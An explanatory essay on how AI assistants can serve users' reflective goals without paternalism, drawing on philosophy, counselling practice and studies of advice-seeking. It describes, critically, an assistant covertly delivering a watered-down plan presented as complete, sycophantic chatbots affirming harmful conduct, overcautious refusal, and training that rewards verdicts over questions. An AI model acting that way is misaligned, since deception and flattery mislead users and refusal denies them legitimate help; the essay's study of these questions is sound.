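# How AI assistants can support users' deeper goals without paternalistic nudging

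## When a request conflicts with what a person wants on reflection

Sometimes a person asks an AI assistant for something that conflicts with what they want on reflection, and the assistant has some reason to know this. For example, a user tells an assistant that they want to stop working at night. A month later, at 11 p.m., they ask the same assistant, which keeps a record of earlier conversations, for a plan to finish a report by morning.

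The request is what the user asks the assistant to do now, in this case write the plan. A reflective goal is an aim the person endorses when thinking it over, such as this user's aim to stop working at night. It can differ from the purpose behind a request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a user's "immediate desires" from their "final goals", the deeper motives behind what they ask for. The final goal behind the 11 p.m. request is presumably a finished report, which an all-night plan serves well. The wish to stop working at night conflicts with both the plan and the deadline.

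When a user's request conflicts with their goal, they may be ambivalent. In *Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rollnick (2023) describe ambivalence about a change as wanting it and not wanting it at the same time. A person can sincerely want their nights free and also want the report done. They may also have changed their mind since setting the goal last month, or have always intended the rule to allow exceptions for deadlines. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that the request is a lapse and the goal is what the user really wants.

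### Three ways to answer

The assistant can comply by writing a good hour-by-hour plan and saying nothing more. This is a reasonable choice because the user is an adult with a deadline, knows things about the job that the assistant does not, and asked for a plan, not an opinion. But the assistant also has a relevant fact that the user supplied and may have lost sight of at the end of a long day. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on building AI around richer models of human values, argues that an assistant that serves only expressed wants will reinforce momentary impulses, even ones that users would later reject.

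The assistant can also steer the user covertly, moving them towards an outcome it has chosen without saying so. It might write a watered-down plan that ends at half past midnight and drops two sections of the report, then present it as the best anyone could do in the time. Or it might slant its framing, dwelling on how badly people write at 3 a.m. and leaving out that the report is nearly done. The user might well sleep better as a result. But they believe they received what they asked for, so they have no reason to object, and if the assistant misjudged how much the deadline mattered, they find out in the morning, when it is too late to act.

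Good intentions do not justify covert paternalism. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes it as the mirror image of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to the paper, both are deception, sycophancy in pursuit of approval and covert paternalism in pursuit of good outcomes. If developers grade a model only by how things turn out for users, the grade does not distinguish an honest, competent answer from a beneficial lie, and the model learns to tell the lie. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announces the company's rules for its models, likewise asks them to avoid "steering users with an agenda" while still working to understand the user's goals.

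The remaining response is to raise the conflict openly and let the user decide. The assistant might write, "Last month you said you wanted to stop working at night. I can plan the whole night, or a shorter version you could send by morning. Which would you like?" It then does what the user picks, and does it properly. The model spec in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written statement of how they should behave, has a similar rule. When a request carries risks the person may not have considered, the model should make them clear and then respect the choice, because the user is the one who lives with the consequences. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Anthropic wants Claude to voice its concern and then attempt the fix the user's way.

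This seems the best of the three, since the user gets both the relevant fact and the plan. But it still has drawbacks. The reminder takes time the user doesn't have, may sound like scolding, and becomes nagging if the assistant repeats it every evening. The wording matters a good deal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can disempower users, includes the sample assistant lines "What matters most to you here?" and "This is ultimately your decision to make". Both return the choice to the user, but neither is much use at 11 p.m. to someone who has already chosen and wants a schedule, unless the assistant provides the schedule too.

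Outright refusal looks cautious and is at least honest, but *Position* treats it as a fallback that satisfies every constraint on an assistant's conduct while giving up the objective of solving the user's problem. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) discusses a similar case while arguing that assistants should be fiduciaries, a legal term for people such as trustees who must act in someone else's interests. In it, a hypothetical user asks for tips on the best vape, and an overbearing fiduciary would turn them away on health grounds. The paper takes this worry seriously and answers that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority.

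The broad direction is fairly clear, and several developers and researchers agree on it, but the details are not settled. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which examines how language models respond to people in distress, observes that overriding a request undermines autonomy, while uncritical compliance gives up a duty of care. It adds that existing alignment methods leave the strategies in between largely unspecified. Working late on a report is less serious than the cases in that paper, but the same gap in guidance applies.

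### Paternalism, nudges and manipulation

Autonomy is a person's ability and right to decide by their own reasons. Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice, or overriding their judgement, for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a stricter analysis with three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing or omitting something if:

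- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the first person does it without the other's consent;
- the first person does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

The watered-down plan meets all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. He counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to have, among the clear cases of interference; the user never agreed to a weaker plan; and the only motive is the user's own good. The open reminder fails the first condition, because telling someone something true and relevant and then doing as they ask does not interfere with their decision. Refusal is harder to classify. Dworkin himself raises the puzzle of a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share in a sibling's care. The motive is paternal, but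 the child had no claim to the money, so it is unclear what liberty the father has interfered with. Similarly, whether a refusing assistant is paternalistic in this strict sense depends on whether users have some claim to its help, which the definition cannot settle.

Philosophers also disagree about when paternalism is acceptable. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks another language. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, he must be free to go. A hard paternalist holds that it can sometimes be right to stop him even then. In the case of the report, the soft view supports only checking that the user has last month's resolution in mind. An assistant can do this by asking, which doesn't stop the user from doing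 anything, so it rarely needs even the soft paternalist's justification. Only the hard view could justify withholding the plan from a user who remembers the resolution and wants to work anyway.

Weak paternalists would interfere only with a person's means, when those are likely to defeat the person's own ends, while strong paternalists would also override ends they think are mistaken. Suppose a user said a month ago that they wanted to stop working at night, and tonight they ask for help with a report. An assistant that covertly steers them toward stopping is choosing between two of their ends, sleep and the report, based on that one remark. Designers may be tempted to see this as only weak paternalism because stopping work at night was the user's own idea.

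Defenders of nudges also claim to serve people's own aims. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of how choices are arranged that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. Examples include placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria and enrolling staff in a pension by default while letting them leave easily. Dworkin points out that many nudges, such as warning labels, are not paternalistic by his conditions because they do not interfere with anyone's liberty.

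The difference between persuading, nudging and manipulating is easiest to see in single sentences that the assistant might write at 11 p.m.

| Kind of influence | What the assistant might write | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading with reasons | "I'd stop at midnight, because you told me you want your nights back and a short summary may be enough for tomorrow." | The user can weigh each reason and reject it |
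| Nudging | "Here is a plan that stops at midnight; tell me if you want one that runs until morning." | A tired person tends to take the plan already in front of them |
| Manipulating | "I really thought you meant it last month, and it's sad to see you give up so soon." | Guilt does the work that reasons should do |

On Dworkin's account, ideal persuasion leaves the person acting on reasons that do support the choice. Persuasion still goes further than raising the conflict, because an assistant that argues for stopping at midnight has picked an outcome and is steering the user toward it, though in a way the user can see and answer. A nudge, such as listing the shorter plan first, keeps every option open but relies on inertia, which is no reason to stop at midnight. The assistant could make the nudge more transparent by saying that it put the shorter plan first because of the user's resolution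 last month. If it hid the longer plan or presented the shorter one as the full job, that would be deception rather than a nudge.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion. Most theories it covers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because it stays hidden from the person; as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason; or as pressure that falls short of force. No single test is enough, because the user can see what the guilt-laden sentence in the table is for and still feel pushed, while the watered-down plan is a trick that involves no pressure. For an assistant, it is sensible to define manipulation broadly, as influence that works through trickery or pressure instead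 of reasons.

Designers rightly point out that there is no neutral way to present a choice, because some plan has to come first and some fact has to go in the opening line. A plan to stop work at midnight can be described as "six hours of sleep" or "a third of the report missing". Nobody can therefore ask an assistant to have no influence, but this does not excuse deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the situation to a packed subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still have no permission to shove a rival for a job out through the closing doors. The same applies to open reminders, since choosing which true fact to mention is also a choice about influence. An assistant that reminds a user of every resolution about rest and none about ambition slants the conversation, even if everything it says is accurate.

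### Two older practices with the same problem

Counsellors faced this difficulty long before AI assistants existed. Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The American psychologist William Miller developed it for people whose drinking was harming them. In an early trial, he had found that counsellors' empathy accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later, while the treatments being compared did no better than one another. Miller (2023) recalls in *The evolution of motivational interviewing* that therapists at a Norwegian clinic in 1982 role-played their difficult clients for him and kept interrupting to ask why he had responded as he did. His answers became *Motivational Interviewing with Problem Drinkers*, the 1983 article that first described the method and treated motivation as something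 that arises between people rather than a fixed trait. Stephen Rollnick, who worked with him from 1989, added the idea of resolving ambivalence, and they published their first book in 1991. MI is meant for situations where the helper sees a change that would do the person good but the person is reluctant. Miller and Rollnick place it between following someone and directing them. The assistant at 11 p.m. is in a similar position, except that its user has already argued for the change once.

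Shared decision-making (SDM) developed in medicine out of dissatisfaction with informed consent. Courts had required doctors to disclose risks, but in practice this often meant only a signed form. Childress and Childress (2020), in *What Does the Evolution From Informed Consent to Shared Decision Making...*, trace SDM to a 1982 report by a US presidential commission on medical ethics, which called for a process of mutual respect and participation instead. In SDM the professional brings knowledge of the options, the patient brings their values, and they decide together. This was a response both to doctors who decided for their patients and to doctors who left patients to decide alone, like the one in a poem Childress and Childress quote, who lists surgery, radiation or death and walks off. Elwyn, Frosch, Rollnick and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, also insist that self-determination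 does not mean abandoning people. An assistant that complies in silence risks a milder form of that abandonment. Some ethicists object that "sharing" is too weak a word when the right to decide belongs to the patient, and the same objection applies to assistants, since the decision belongs to the user.

### Where an assistant differs from a counsellor

Neither practice fully applies to AI assistants. Someone who books a session about their drinking has usually agreed to talk about it. The user with the report came for help with a task, and nothing in the request invites a conversation about how they live. A counsellor's gentle question about what matters to a client is part of the service, but the same question from an assistant, at that hour, can get in the way of the user's work. The assistant therefore has less permission than a counsellor to raise such questions, and perhaps only one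 sentence in which to do it.

The other difference is reach. A counsellor who misreads a client may notice in time to recover, and the mistake affects only that client, whereas a developer who decides how an assistant treats late-night work decides it for everyone who asks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a single written framework for model behaviour across the very broad range of things that users ask every day. Suppose a default puts the early-stopping plan first and changes what only one user in a hundred does. Among a million such users, that is ten thousand changed nights, some much better and some ending in missed deadlines, and no user could detect the pattern from their own conversation. This reach also gives a company's view of a good life far more influence than any counsellor's. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for building AI that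 supports human flourishing, but leaves open whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some mixture of them have the standing to define it.

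## How assistants answer personal questions now, and what follows

When people bring personal questions to AI assistants, they often ask for a verdict, and the assistants often give one. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence. It examines what people ask of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, when a question has no agreed right answer and depends heavily on the asker's values. Examples include whether to leave a job and whether a friend was right to be annoyed.

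### What people ask for

Cheng and colleagues say that a person uses an LLM as an oracle when they ask it to supply an interpretation, judgement, decision or script. Each of these four roles has a counterpart in which the model offers information or technical help and the person does the judging. The examples below apply the eight roles to the user who wanted to stop working at night.

| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
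|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep working so late?" | Contextualizer: "What are some common reasons people work late?" |
| Making a judgement | Evaluator: "Was it selfish to miss dinner for this?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see my missing dinner?" |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: "Should I stop at midnight?" | Strategist: "What are my options for tonight?" |
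| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write my partner an apology" | Editor: "Make my apology shorter" |

Oracle use is not a problem in itself. One of the paper's examples of a Decision-maker request asks for a plan for the evening, which is close to what the user wants at 11 p.m. Someone who knows what they want loses little by letting an assistant set the schedule. Cheng and colleagues take no position on which questions people can reasonably hand over. They argue that it may depend on whether the answer preserved the person's autonomy and served their goals, and the wording of a request shows neither.

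To measure oracle use at scale, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort messages into the eight roles or mark them as not applicable. They ran it first on two public collections of conversations. WildChat covers ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and ThoughtTrace covers 1,058 people's conversations with various models in 2026. In both, more than 90% of requests about beliefs (understanding someone or judging something) took the oracle form, compared with between 44% and 56% of requests about actions.

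Public collections cannot show how one person's habits change over several years, so the researchers also built a tool for donating chat histories. Fifty-two adults in the United States uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, containing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The tool labelled the messages and showed each donor charts of their use. The researchers received the labels but not the text.

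About 30,600 of those messages were personal questions. The odds that a given person would ask one in the oracle form rose by 40% a year (95% confidence interval 20% to 63%). At that rate, someone who began by asking half of their personal questions this way would ask about 58% of them this way a year later. The estimate compares each donor with their own earlier messages, which matters because only three donors had any messages in the earliest quarter. Requests to decide and to interpret became more common, while requests to lay out options became rarer.

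As a share of all messages, oracle requests rose much less. The odds that a message was an oracle request went up by 9% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, partly because donors asked for less ghost-writing. When the researchers left out writing tasks, the oracle share of all messages did rise. Donors also sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle requests per person more than doubled. WildChat, which covers an earlier and shorter period, shows no overall rise in the oracle share of personal questions.

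Gemini's labels are imperfect. Two human annotators checked 219 messages, and each agreed with Gemini on a little over 70% of them, about as often as they agreed with each other. The Interpreter label, which grew fastest in the donated data, was the least reliable of the common ones. Of 30 messages that Gemini gave that label, one annotator agreed on 9 and the other on 14. Many of the disputed messages were requests for a judgement, which also count as oracle use, so the overall trend is more reliable than the trend for the Interpreter role.

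### What people think of their own habits

Before uploading anything, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions third, but it was the most common role in their histories. They ranked getting more information to make a judgement second, but it was the second least common. Some of this gap may exist because donors and Gemini understood the roles differently, although 92% of donors agreed afterwards that the report reflected how they used AI.

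Many disliked what they saw. When the researchers asked for one change they would make, 19 of the 52 said they would rely less on AI for judgements and decisions. One donor said that under stress, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me", and that they went back to working things out for themselves when life calmed down. This person's wish to decide for themselves is a reflective goal, and each request for a decision they make under stress conflicts with it. The conflict is about how the assistant answers, regardless of the question's topic.

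Most participants still wanted direction from assistants. Asked how they would like an AI system to respond to subjective personal questions, 30 of the 52 wanted at least as much direction as support for their own reasoning. Of these, 24 chose an equal balance and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. The other 22 leaned towards getting help to reach their own conclusion. The wording may have affected their answers, because they had just seen charts that labelled the two styles "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people like to see themselves in the first description. The sample is also small, and it consists of people who use AI heavily for personal matters and were willing to upload their histories. Nobody has yet followed them to see whether they changed anything.

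People also seem to ask AI for decisions more readily than they ask each other. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a real decision they were unsure about, such as whether to ask for a raise, with a partner labelled either as an AI or as another participant. Both partners were LLMs, with one role-playing a human. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the partner labelled as AI, compared with 11.1% for the one labelled as human. The role-playing model also wrote differently, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

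### Whether people act on the advice

How much the form of an answer matters depends partly on whether people act on it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, tested this in a randomised trial. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reported the first version, with 2,302 people and one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. An expanded version followed in August 2026, covering 6,474 adults in the UK and three models (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro). *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026) summarised it for the Japanese news site ITmedia.

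Each participant talked with a model for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies and interests. In the advice groups, the researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether the model could see personal details about the participant. They measured mood and well-being before and after the conversation and again two to three weeks later, when they also asked whether people had followed the advice.

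Between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 55.4% of those who chatted about hobbies. Even when the advice carried high stakes, more than 65% reported following it. But their well-being showed no lasting benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than the hobby group, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ meaningfully. Those who acted on the advice reported feeling better, but so did those who acted on advice about hobbies, so talking through a personal problem seems to have added no further benefit.

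*AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a second Japanese summary, from ぱふぅ家のホームページ, reports that well-being rose briefly in both groups and then returned to where it had started, so the trial does not show that AI advice made people worse off. It also reports that the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, and that without the filter, 73 participants might have received at least one. People who use ordinary assistants don't have the researchers' filter, and they may come back with the same problem every evening for months.

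In the first version, 77.7% of participants followed GPT-4o's advice when it could see their personal details, compared with 73.6% when it could not. Luettgau and colleagues also found that people who received personalised advice had higher well-being at follow-up than those who received unpersonalised advice. The difference in advice-following is only about four percentage points, but an assistant that remembers a user's resolution from last month probably has a little more influence than one that does not. Whether that influence helps or harms the user depends on how well the assistant has understood them.

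The figure of three in four may overstate the model's influence, because it relies on self-reports and people may have counted things they would have done anyway. Someone who already meant to see a doctor, got the same advice from the model and then went can truthfully report following its advice. More than half of the hobby group also reported following advice, although their conversation was not meant to solve any problem. The difference of roughly 20 points between the groups is a better guide to what the personal conversations added, but it doesn't measure how many people made a different choice because of the model.

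Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured choices with real money at stake and found no such difference. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how to split any winnings between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

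People who talked to the chatbot gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to a person gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. None of these differences was statistically significant. The data were more than five times as likely if human and chatbot advice had the same effect as if their effects differed, but only about 2.4 times as likely if chatbot advice had no effect on giving as if it had one. The experiment therefore leaves open the possibility that chatbot advice slightly reduces giving, but it does rule out the idea that a chatbot can talk people into anything.

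The chat logs suggest why donations changed so little. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the £97, it gave the whole amount to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model came to resemble the people it advised by accommodating their views. Participants' planned donations before the chat were by far the best predictor of what they gave afterward.

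The two studies are compatible. The donors faced one clear, limited choice and most already had a figure in mind, while people in the British trial brought open-ended problems and left with a list of things to try. If assistants mostly agree with what people already lean towards, many people will report following advice that changed little. People also weigh the reasons they hear. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that few people adopted badly justified advice.

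### Advice that flatters

An assistant that mostly agrees with people is less likely to steer them towards its own goals, but it can strengthen an impulse they would reject on reflection. In March 2026, *Science* published a study led by Myra Cheng on sycophancy in personal advice. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that chatbots tended to go along with users even when they described harmful or illegal behaviour. In the study's controlled experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, and more certain that they were right.

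Maier and colleagues point out that the human advice in that study came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where users expect to argue, so ordinary human advisers might flatter more than the study suggests. Their own experiment put human and AI advisers in the same situation, and the chatbot still affirmed what the person was doing more often, in 87% of conversations compared with 47% for human advisers. The chatbot never challenged the person outright, and human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations.

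Participants noticed that the chatbot agreed with them more than the human advisers did, but they still rated it as more rational and trustworthy. Participants who found the advice more sycophantic also found the adviser less manipulative, whether the adviser was a chatbot or a human. This is a problem for developers who expect users to report manipulation. Users who feel that an assistant respects their choices may only be noticing that it agrees with them.

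Bluntness alone may not restore users' independence. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week randomised trial in which 1,015 people talked regularly with a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The researchers suggest that when a chatbot gives judgements, people ask for more, even if the judgements are unwelcome. The differences are small, and the share did not grow faster in one group than in another.

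Sycophancy can do more damage when a person acts on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their value judgements with its own or leading them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but at that rate a service with a hundred million conversations a day would still have up to a hundred thousand severe cases daily. Rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships. In some cases, Claude wrote complete scripts for emotionally loaded messages, and users appeared to send them word for word.

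Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Those ratings may be justified. Someone who has dreaded writing to their sister for a week may be grateful when an assistant writes the message, and never regret it. But someone else may wish a month later that they had found their own words, and a rating given at the time cannot distinguish between the two.

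### Making answers less oracular

An oracular response gives the user a judgement, decision or script in reply to a subjective personal question. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, advising them to do one is oracular, even if the advice comes with good evidence. Giving them facts about PhD programmes or asking questions that help them reflect is not oracular. Persuading someone with honest reasons is therefore oracular, but the open reminder at 11 p.m. is not.

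Cheng and colleagues tried several ways to reduce oracular responses in seven models, three from large companies and four smaller ones whose weights anyone can download. The simplest was to add a sentence to the prompt about what the user wanted. Saying that the user wanted to work the matter out for themselves consistently reduced oracular responses, while saying that they wanted an answer as fast as possible increased them. Saying that they wanted to build lasting understanding had a weaker and less consistent effect.

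The researchers then let each model choose which of these goals applied before it answered. The three company models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the goal of getting a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, while the smaller models chose it at most 8% of the time. So the company models can hold back a verdict when they classify the user as wanting to think, but they classify about half of personal questions as requests for a fast answer. Those classifications may often be right, but nobody checked them against what the users wanted.

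Asking models to think about users' long-term goals did not make their answers less oracular. Before responding, the model had to list the three most plausible long-term goals behind a request, with a probability for each. A likely reason this failed is that knowing a long-term goal helps a model decide what to recommend, but not whether to recommend anything. A model that guesses "this person wants a stable career" can use the guess to decide about the PhD with even more confidence. Similarly, an assistant that knows at 11 p.m. that the user wants their nights back could still respond with an open question, a lecture or a plan that quietly stops at midnight.

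The other approach was to retrain the four smaller models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. The researchers took 6,821 prompts that had received oracular responses, had Gemini write a less oracular response to each, and marked the new response as preferred. Retraining reduced oracular responses about as much as prompting did, and the retrained models also asked more clarifying questions.

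The researchers showed 198 people ten prompts each, with an original response and a less oracular one from a retrained model. Those who picked the response they preferred chose the less oracular one 46% of the time, significantly less than half. Others picked the response they would want if they were trying to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation. They chose the less oracular one 53.1% of the time, significantly more often than the first group but not clearly more than half.

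A 46% share indicates only a mild preference for being given a verdict. The comparison also involved small models, and some of the retrained ones may have written worse prose as well as giving fewer verdicts. The experiment does show that people judge the same kinds of answer differently depending on what they have in mind. The study measured only preferences, so it is still unknown whether answers with fewer verdicts lead to better decisions or leave people more capable of making their own.

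### Why training on approval favours answering over asking

Developers commonly train assistants on human judgements of which reply is better. The process can favour verdicts over questions without anyone intending it:

1. The model produces two replies to a personal question, for example a firm recommendation and a question about what matters to the user.
2. A rater, or the user, picks the reply they like better there and then. The recommendation looks complete. The question takes effort to answer, and any good it does comes at least one turn later, after the rating.
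3. The developer trains the model to produce more of what people picked, often by way of a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human ratings.
4. The updated model recommends more and asks less. Users get used to this and bring more requests for verdicts, and their ratings of those conversations feed the next round.

The last step, that oracular answers encourage oracle requests, is Cheng and colleagues' hypothesis, and they have not shown the full loop. The third step has better evidence. When they scored their retrained models with an existing reward model, the models that had reduced oracular responses the most received the lowest quality scores. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' clarifying questions, which are less immediately helpful.

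Even a mild preference can have a large effect after training. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring one reply to another depends on the difference between their rewards, *r*, through a logistic curve. If raters prefer the oracular response 54% of the time, the difference is

*r*(oracular) − *r*(other) = ln(0.54 / 0.46) ≈ 0.16.

Training then raises the model's expected reward while penalising drift from its starting point, and a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of the oracular response over the other one by exp(0.16 / β), which is about five when β = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used for DPO. A model that initially gave both kinds of response equally often would end up giving the oracular one about 83% of the time.

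This calculation is idealised, since real training rarely reaches the ideal solution and developers combine approval with other signals, including written rules against sycophancy. The 54% is also an average over many prompts, and for some of them a question may well be the more popular reply. But the calculation shows why a developer can't dismiss the preference as too slight to matter, because training amplifies small advantages.

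The same mechanism can also work in the other direction. In the DPO experiment, the researchers decided which responses counted as better, and training shifted the models toward those responses. Developers could ask raters to judge responses on behalf of someone who wants to think a decision through, or ask users to rate a conversation a few weeks later, when they know how things turned out. Delayed ratings are more expensive to collect, and users may have forgotten the conversation by then, but they would at least let users see whether a clarifying question helped before rating it.

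### What OpenAI asks of its models, and how models compare

When a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's broader, long-term goals, OpenAI's Model Spec already tells the assistant to mention the discrepancy briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision once they have understood the concern. The assistant is therefore already supposed to give something other than the most popular reply. This instruction is very close to the open reminder at 11 p.m., and it guards against paternalism in the same way.

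The rule against having an agenda forbids not only lying but also steering users towards the assistant's own ends by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts, or by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others. The watered-down plan would break this rule. The Model Spec is more cautious about clarifying questions. It asks the assistant to weigh the burden of asking against the risk of guessing wrong, and often to attempt the task first and then say what further information would help. This approach works better for the late worker, who needs a schedule, than for someone wondering whether to end a marriage.

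OpenAI addressed that kind of question separately in an August 2025 statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. If a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, for example, the company wrote that ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. It promised new behaviour for such high-stakes personal decisions.

A year later, Cheng and colleagues compared how models from several developers responded to the same personal questions, and GPT-5.5 gave oracular responses more consistently than any other model family. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because most of the questions were everyday ones rather than high-stakes decisions, and the researchers used the model through its programming interface, where it may behave differently than in the ChatGPT app. Still, the result suggests that whatever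 restraint OpenAI trained in for break-ups did not extend to personal questions in general. The pattern was not limited to OpenAI, since the larger commercial models were generally more oracular on the ThoughtTrace questions than the small downloadable ones.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests such behaviour more broadly. LLMs wrote and checked simulated user messages, and another LLM scored assistants' replies against a rubric. The test covers six behaviours that support a person's control over their own life: asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. The assistants tested gave low to moderate support overall, and more capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding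 manipulation of users' values. An assistant can therefore leave a decision to the user and still press its own values on them while they make it.

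## Working out what a person wants on reflection

Before an assistant can raise a conflict between a request and a reflective goal, it needs some idea of what the goal is. It cannot observe the goal directly, so it has to guess from the present request, the user's earlier statements, their past behaviour and context such as the time of day or a deadline. It can be more or less confident in that guess. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system that does this by listing possible goals in plain language, giving each a probability and revising the probabilities as the conversation goes on.

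Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose that AI assistants used at work keep a lasting record of people's goals. They explain that this record is hard to fill in because even a complete account of what a person has done may not show what they want to do next. They also cite research in which people describing their own goals often left out objectives that they later recognised as important.

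In the case of the user who asks at 11 p.m. for a plan to work through the night, last month's remark about stopping night work has at least four readings:

- The user meant a strict rule and still holds it, so tonight's request is a lapse.
- The rule allows exceptions for deadlines.
- The user has since changed their mind.
- The rule was never firm, and the user was thinking aloud after a bad week.

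As an invented example, suppose the assistant starts by giving each of the four readings a 25% chance, and that a user with a report due would ask for an all-night plan 20% of the time under the strict reading and 60% of the time under each of the others. After the request, the chance of the strict reading falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 10%, and each of the others rises to 30%. The request makes a lapse less likely, but it doesn't help the assistant choose among the other three readings. Without a deadline, the user would be no more likely to make the request under the second reading than under the strict one, and both readings would end up at 12.5%.

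Better evidence would separate the readings. From strongest to weakest, a reasonable ranking is:

1. **What the user says tonight with both the resolution and the deadline in view.** This is current and concerns this exact case, although a tired person may answer in haste.
2. **An earlier statement that gives reasons or limits.** "No night work, even for deadlines, because it made me ill last winter" would almost rule out the second reading. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which people gave more stable statements of preference after a prompt to think about trade-offs.
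3. **A bare earlier statement.** This is all the assistant has. It shows that the wish existed a month ago, but not whether the user would make exceptions.
4. **A pattern of behaviour.** Twenty evenings of stopping on time suggest that the resolution is alive. Twenty late nights fit a goal the user has dropped, but also one they are struggling to keep.
5. **The request alone.** It shows what the user wants now and little about what they would endorse.
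6. **Generalisations about people.** Most people may regret working all night, but this user may not be like most people.

### Desires about desires

This ranking assumes that a wish gains authority when a person has thought it over. The best-known account of why it might is in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to finish the report tonight. A second-order desire is about a first-order one, such as wanting to be rid of the urge to work at night. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

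He compared two addicts who crave the same drug. The unwilling addict wants not to act on the craving, and feels overpowered when he does. The willing addict is glad to have it. Both take the drug, so an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour alone. If the late worker wants to act on their desire for free evenings but keeps working anyway, they resemble the unwilling addict, and an assistant that plans the night's work is helping them act on a desire they reject.

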